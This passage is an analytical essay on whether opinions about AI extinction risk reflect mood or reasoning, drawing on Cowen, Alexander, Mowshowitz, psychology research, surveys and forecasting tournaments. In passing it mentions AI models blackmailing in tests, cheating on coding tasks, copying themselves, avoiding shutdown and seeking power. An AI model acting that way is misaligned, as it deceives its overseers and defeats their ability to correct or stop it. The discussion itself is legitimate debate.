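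The best defense of Cowen is that the list is arbitrary, and so is the share of it that counts as disaster. Splitting each of the 70 harmless futures into ten variants, and giving all the scenarios on the new list equal chances, lowers the risk to 30 in 730, or about 4 percent. Splitting the 30 disasters instead raises it to 300 in 370, or about 81 percent, though nothing about AI has changed. Alexander made much the same point against optimists. He imagined aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years, and asked whether that is one scenario in the same sense as "the aliens want to study us".

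So counting possible futures can't show that the risk is high, as a pessimist would argue, or low, as Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" suggests. Alexander complained that the phrase might mean 33 percent, 5 to 10 percent or 1 percent, and that it let Cowen avoid choosing among them.

Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance has a similar weakness. He says a person who knows nothing should answer 50 percent when asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". By the same rule, that person would give 50 percent each to a bloxor being red, blue and green, which adds up to 150 percent and is impossible if a bloxor has only one color. The rule is more useful as a reminder that anyone with a different figure in mind is relying on some information and should say what it is.

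Cowen replied to the post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Alexander linked to that reply and to his own response, and noted that part of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood Cowen. Alexander's paraphrase, "It'll be fine," is rough, because Cowen had predicted a great deal of harm in absolute terms and based much of his case for going ahead with AI on the claim that the calm is ending anyway. Alexander's criticism does not address that claim, but it does apply to Cowen's treatment of extinction. Cowen called extinction a distant possibility, and his only support was that every other possibility is distant too.

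### Was Cowen arguing for a mood?

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its prominent signatories included many people from leading AI companies. In his Bloomberg Opinion column *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen predicted that the statement would produce more backlash than agreement.

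Cowen said in passing that he does not think AI poses an extinction risk on its current path. Nearly all the rest of the column is about how people would react to the statement. He argued that talk of extinction would bring in the national security establishment, which would speed AI up because it wants to beat foreign rivals. The public would also ask why signatories who build AI don't simply stop. Cowen conceded that they could fairly answer that someone less responsible might replace them, but he warned that "if you are explaining, you are losing". He thought too many of the prominent signatories came from the West Coast, and asked where the community bankers and auto dealership owners were. He also objected that the signatories offered no recommendations, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would. He considered even the comparison with pandemics unwise, because pandemic preparation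 is a "political stinker".

Mowshowitz found these arguments, and a long essay on AI by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, "bizarrely poor". Because he regarded both men as highly intelligent and well-meaning, he looked for an explanation and proposed the Dial of Progress, his image of a public debate that can only be for or against progress as a whole. In this theory, a single dial controls how freely society allows everything from housing to energy to AI. Civilization will prosper if people turn it up and perish if they turn it down. Ideally, people would turn it up almost everywhere and make a narrow exception for the risk of extinction, but the public cannot handle such a fine distinction, so any talk of extinction counts as opposition to progress in general. Cowen and Andreessen, according to the theory, therefore promote progress with whatever arguments are effective, and care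 more about the effect on the public mood than about whether each argument is sound.

By August 2023 the theory had reached a wider audience through the EconTalk episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress*, in which Mowshowitz discussed it with Russ Roberts. Roberts had interviewed Cowen about AI risk that May.

Mowshowitz describes something slightly different from mood affiliation. In Cowen's definition, the mood determines what a person believes, but a believer in the dial might reach his beliefs by careful reasoning and then choose his public arguments for the mood they spread. The closest of Cowen's examples from 2011 is the person who judges every analysis by whether it raises or lowers the status of Republicans.

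Mowshowitz cites as evidence an exchange of 31 March 2020 between Cowen and Robin Hanson, his colleague at George Mason. Hanson had proposed letting small groups of people deliberately infect themselves with Covid in controlled isolation, to reduce the total harm. Cowen had labeled an article about the weak Dutch lockdown "Hansonian Netherlands", and Hanson protested that he had never argued for letting the virus run wild. Cowen replied that his proposal would amount to that in practice, because everything "gets filtered through public choice", meaning politics. "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent," he wrote. Hanson asked whether merely allowing people to infect themselves deliberately would lead governments to let the pandemic run wild, and Cowen said yes.

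This shows that Cowen has judged a proposal by the crude message the public would take from it, but not that he would use arguments he thinks are bad. He told Hanson what he was doing and gave a reason that Hanson could dispute. There is a similar excuse for the Bloomberg column, since a petition is a political act and it is fair to ask whether it will work.

Mowshowitz partly agreed with the view he attributed to Cowen. He thought a single dial "somewhat exists" and would turn it all the way up if he controlled it, even though that would also speed up AI. He thought people in a prosperous society with more hope for the future would make better decisions about AI. He suspected that believers in the dial were losing nearly everywhere else and had come to see AI as their last hope. But he asked them to stop using arguments "as soldiers", which he said led to Bulverism, among other things.

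He then offered several trades. The two sides could discuss honestly how far the one-dial theory is true, which would do little harm in public if most people ignore nuance anyway. Worried people could concentrate on private work with AI companies and officials, in return for support there. They could ask for heavy investment in safety instead of a slowdown, and he cited the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion of matching every dollar spent on making AI more capable with a dollar on keeping it from killing us. They could also campaign harder for housing, energy and immigration if the other side did the same. Cowen had said in a lecture that he was tired of talking about extinction risk, so Mowshowitz suggested he politely decline to discuss it in public.

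Most of these offers make sense only if the theory is right, because if Cowen means what he says, he has no hidden strategy to give up in exchange.

One of Mowshowitz's readers said he had been interpreting Cowen the same way for weeks. Others preferred to explain the arguments, mainly Andreessen's, as plain motivated reasoning. One wrote that Andreessen gains from being a thought leader because it brings startups and investors to his firm, and asked how the theory could fit someone who opposed new housing near his own home. Another thought Andreessen just argued badly, and pointed to his defense of cryptocurrency ventures his firm had invested in. A third said the theory itself sounded like a story people tell themselves to feel clever about crude messaging.

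Mowshowitz presented the Dial of Progress as a theory and invited correction. It is still a guess about motives, open to the same objection that Cowen faces over copes. It starts from the judgment that certain arguments are bad and then explains why clever people make them. Mowshowitz had at least answered Cowen's March essay point by point before he speculated about its author. But in that answer he had also given a simpler explanation, that Cowen was applying to AI the radical agnosticism of his earlier book *Stubborn Attachments*. If Cowen has long believed that nobody can foresee the distant future, he could say so about AI without any secret plan. The theory is also hard to refute because it allows believers in the dial to support safety work quietly, so Cowen's grants for alignment research fit it as well as his dismissive columns do.

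### A civilization's self-confidence

A more direct way to test whether Cowen argues from a mood is to apply his own definition to his words, most obviously to the March essay's appeal to a civilization's self-confidence. When Cowen asked what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence, Mowshowitz answered, "The kind of civilization that wants to survive." He did not want a society so anxious to look confident that it would commit suicide.

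Cowen's appeal does not address whether AI is likely to kill people, even though a society might build a dangerous machine out of confidence or refuse a safe one out of timidity. To that extent, he bases the policy on an attitude. A charitable reader could take him to mean that societies which refuse powerful technologies decline, which is a factual claim, but he offers no evidence for it there.

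Cowen's definition also requires the mood to come first and the views to follow, which can't be established from one passage. He had other arguments for going ahead, including the precedent of printing and the rivalry with China, and these don't depend on his appeal to confidence. His views also differ from a simple booster's, since he forecasts only modest growth.

### Calm people who expect disaster

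Both sides so far have treated a mood as a reason to trust someone's reasoning less. Luke Muehlhauser (2021), in *Musk's non-missing mood*, instead used mood as evidence of whether people believe what they say. He and his colleagues spoke to many machine learning researchers who put the chance that AI will destroy human civilization within a few decades at 5, 15 or even 40 percent. Many of them didn't seem to be upset or to be doing anything about it. Muehlhauser thought they had a missing mood in Caplan's sense.

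Muehlhauser contrasted them with Elon Musk. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about AI, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath and said he had tried for years to get people to slow down and regulate it. "Nobody listened," he repeated. He had raised the danger with President Obama, with Congress and at a meeting of all fifty governors. Muehlhauser doubted that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, could avert a catastrophe, but believed that Musk had founded it for that purpose and felt the danger "in his bones".

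Readers offered other explanations for the calm. One argued that anxiety returns to its usual level within weeks or months, even after a death sentence. He thought AI would probably kill his young children, but he had stopped talking about it because his gloom had made his wife angry and he saw nothing he could do. By Muehlhauser's test, he would seem not to believe it. Another reader said that most people live calmly with the risk of cancer, which is about as likely to strike them or someone they love. He added that people start to care about the fate of mankind only when they think they can make a difference, and that Musk had good reason to think he could.

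These objections weaken the evidence from a person's manner more than the evidence from his actions. A researcher can be calm by temperament, but if he puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent and has useful skills, it is fair to ask why he has not changed his work. Cowen asked a similar question in 2026 about worriers who don't buy insurance against a market crash. A person could answer both questions by saying that he sees no useful action to take.

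If worried people are visibly distressed, a critic can also say that emotion is driving their views, and if they are calm, he can say that they don't really hold those views. If he uses both arguments, nothing a worried person feels could count as evidence against his diagnosis.

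## What would show that a view of AI comes from mood

A useful test of mood has to look beyond a person's manner. One possible test, used by psychologists, is to compare how people rate a technology's risks with how they rate its benefits, because a person who judges by feeling will let the same feeling influence both ratings.

### Feelings and judgments of risk

The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge the risks and benefits of a thing partly by how one feels about it. People who rate a technology as riskier usually rate it as less beneficial. In reality, risks and benefits should rise together if anything, because societies seldom tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that a general liking or dislike produces both ratings, and tested this in two experiments.

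In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks, for risk and for benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. Hurried people have less time to reason, so they should rely more on feeling. Their risk and benefit ratings should therefore be more strongly opposed. The average correlation between risk and benefit for an item was indeed −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, where −1 would mean that the ratings always moved in exactly opposite directions. When the researchers compared each student's ratings across the items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and of borderline statistical significance.

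In the other experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a short passage about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power has a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about benefits. But the passages shifted the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time and the opposite way 23 percent of the time.

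Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 American and British participants. The result held, except that reading about low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier. But they pointed out that neither experiment shows that feelings connect the two ratings. A student who reads that nuclear plants are safe might instead reason that safe plants seldom shut down and therefore supply more electricity. The researchers also asked the American participants how pleasant they felt at that moment, and found evidence that the link between risk and benefit can depend on passing mood.

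Judgments of AI show the same opposition between risk and benefit. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a survey of 1,100 people in Germany, who each rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71 about what AI might do within ten years. People who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares these respondents with 119 academic AI experts, for whom the correlation was only −0.30. Some of the link may come from which statements each person was given. One statement was that criminals will misuse AI, and anyone who drew several like it had good reason to rate AI as both riskier and less useful.

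*LLMs for health* (2026), a survey on health chatbots, fits less well with the idea that a single feeling produces judgments of both benefit and risk. If it did, the same traits should predict both judgments, in opposite directions. In the survey, people who had used chatbots or who trusted institutions more saw greater benefits, while more educated people and those on the political left saw greater risks.

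These studies concern the public and academic researchers, and nobody has run them on the writers in this dispute. Still, the writers' published views do not follow the pattern of the affect heuristic, in which people who like a technology rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the opposite. Mowshowitz expects both great benefits and great danger from AI. Cowen thinks extinction is unlikely but expects only a modest gain in growth.

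### Why opinions cluster

The bundles of views that made Cowen suspect mood can also come from a single premise.

Suppose two people agree that highly capable AI would raise the risk of catastrophe from 1 to 30 percent and the chance of mass job loss from 10 to 60 percent. They disagree only about whether such AI will arrive, which one considers 80 percent likely and the other 20 percent. The first person's risk of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 1, or about 24 percent, and the second person's is about 7 percent. Their estimates for mass job loss are 50 and 20 percent. The first person looks more pessimistic about everything, although mood played no part. To find out whether mood is involved, one would have to ask them how dangerous capable AI would be if it came. If they also disagreed about that and about other independent questions, always in the same direction, mood would become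 a better explanation.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation. The clusters are weak evidence of mood because the beliefs within them support one another. For example, a tool without goals would not resist being turned off. The clusters also overlap. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with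 both.

The least concerned people in the survey were also the least familiar with the arguments. About 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to survive and gain power. Mowshowitz's case rests on this idea. Ignorance may keep people calm, but people who find the subject silly also have little reason to read about it. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship program.

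In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, studied a disagreement about AI risk that ignorance cannot explain. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI, and had them read, argue and forecast for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

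The two groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. If nearly all the danger comes from AI of that kind, their forecasts imply that the worried group put the risk from it at roughly 23 percent and the skeptics at roughly 0.13 percent. So unlike the gap in the example, this one comes from disagreement about how dangerous capable AI would be.

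Temperament alone does not explain the gap well either. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and added other grave outcomes, such as a collapse in human well-being, the worried group put the chance at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent. A general optimist would hardly accept a 30 percent chance of such outcomes. The skeptics expected the danger much later. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group. The two groups also relied on different precedents. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Alexander had described much the same choice of base rates in his reply to Cowen.

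The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary asked whether they trust such arguments on every subject, because if they trust them only on AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. The first reader's question would make a good test of mood affiliation, and the institute lists it among the subjects for further research. The institute also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That fits Althouse's idea that people take their views from those around them, though following well-informed peers can also be sensible.

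### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

A mood can persist whatever the news, so people who say beforehand what would change their minds give some evidence that their views don't come from mood. Both groups in the institute's study did so. One of their best questions was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics said such a finding would make them more worried, and the worried group said they would be less worried without one. But the participants expected even one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups.

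Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares of making no predictions that could fail, and compare the method of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to theology. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that training gives AIs alien preferences that developers can't foresee. Their examples include models that resorted to blackmail in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are human failings, and that millions of people talk to AIs every day but rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

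One reader objected that the dangerous behavior might not appear until systems are far more capable. That may be true, but it postpones the test until failing it could be fatal. It is similarly hard to see what a present-day AI could do that would count against Barnett and colleagues, because they classify the bad behavior as human and dismiss strange responses to hostile prompts as a poor guide to later systems. They also have a stake in the answer, since they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, in reply to people who say its work will destroy the world. And they criticize only one book, while other people worried about AI have named evidence that would change their minds.

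### How Cowen's three checks turn out

Cowen's first check was peer review, and the worriers have submitted more work to it than his remarks suggest. In 2024, for instance, a paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann passed review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It argues that trained AIs may come to seek power. Economists have also begun to model the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much a society should pay to remove it. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The paper lists experts' figures from 0 to almost 100 percent but makes no prediction of its own.

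Referees can check such a model's reasoning, but they have little basis for checking the probability that goes into it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, explains that p(doom) has no standard method of calculation and each figure reflects one person's judgment. Cowen is right that people worried about AI risk lack a literature like the one on climate change, where researchers can compare forecasts with measurements. But this gap weakens both sides' arguments, because researchers have not established that the risk is small either.

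His second check was market prices. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates show what investors expect from AI. People who think they will soon be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In a simple version of the textbook model, the interest rate after inflation is the sum of people's impatience, the growth rate they expect, and the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1 percent, expected growth at 2 percent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected growth of 30 percent, it would be 31 percent. Actual rates were far lower, so the three concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy soon.

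This supports Cowen against the boosters who expect explosive growth. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. A 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate, too little to distinguish from the effects of other things that move it. The same risk concentrated in the next ten years would add about 2.2 points, which would be easier to see.

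The main objection to using prices here is that nobody can collect on a bet on extinction. An investor who thinks others expect too little growth can bet on higher interest rates and profit if the boom comes. One who thinks others underrate the risk of extinction profits only if they become alarmed before it happens. He could borrow and spend the money now, but he can't borrow enough to move world interest rates, and he will have to repay it if he is wrong. Trading therefore corrects mistakes about growth better than mistakes about extinction. Cowen answers that alarm would come before the end, but that is itself a forecast about how an AI disaster would unfold.

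The third check, superforecasters, favors Cowen most clearly. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, against 3 percent for domain experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. But the superforecasters underestimated progress in AI even more than the domain experts did, giving advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, against the experts' 24.6 percent. This weakens the case for deferring to them on AI, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction. Even 0.38 percent is a large risk when it applies to eight billion people, and many of the skeptics in the 2023 study considered their own estimates worryingly high.

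By 2026, superforecasters and experts hardly differed about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups estimated when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute plans to question this panel for three years, and it also asks about catastrophes caused by AI. The answers should therefore show whether forecasters who are surprised by AI's progress also revise their estimates of its danger. If they never revised those estimates, whatever happened, that would be a reason to suspect that the estimates rested on something other than evidence.

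### Can the public handle more than one dial?

Mowshowitz's Dial of Progress assumes that the public can only be for or against progress as a whole. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI nonetheless asked publicly for a narrow exception. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). It would be strange for them to propose this if they believed that any talk of danger turns people against progress in general. They may have other motives, since *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that talk of existential risk can help AI companies recruit staff, attract investment and shape regulation in their favor.

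The proposal shows only that two executives can favor AI and also want limits on it, but surveys suggest that the public draws some distinctions too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.64 between support for slowing AI down and support for banning advanced AI. A high correlation is expected, because anyone who wants a ban has reason to welcome a slowdown too, but more than half of the variation in one answer is not explained by the other. The Germans in the 2024 survey liked the idea of AI as a conversation partner in elderly care and strongly disliked the idea of AI supervising their private lives. When asked what the governance of AI should focus on, 45 percent chose human control and supervision.

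AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8 percent think AI is developing too slowly. Of the Americans polled by Quinnipiac that September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Cowen had predicted in 2023 that the extinction statement would produce more backlash than agreement, and the public now seems closer to the signatories than to him. The polls can't show that the statement contributed to this concern, since people also worry about their jobs.

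They don't settle Mowshowitz's question either, because they cover only AI. If there is one dial, people who want AI slowed should also be more hostile to new housing, nuclear power and other kinds of growth, after allowing for age and politics. An experiment like the one in Oregon could test the theory more directly. Researchers would ask people about all these subjects, have half of them read a warning about extinction from AI, and ask again. If support for housing and nuclear power fell among those who had read the warning, that would be the first direct evidence for Mowshowitz's theory.
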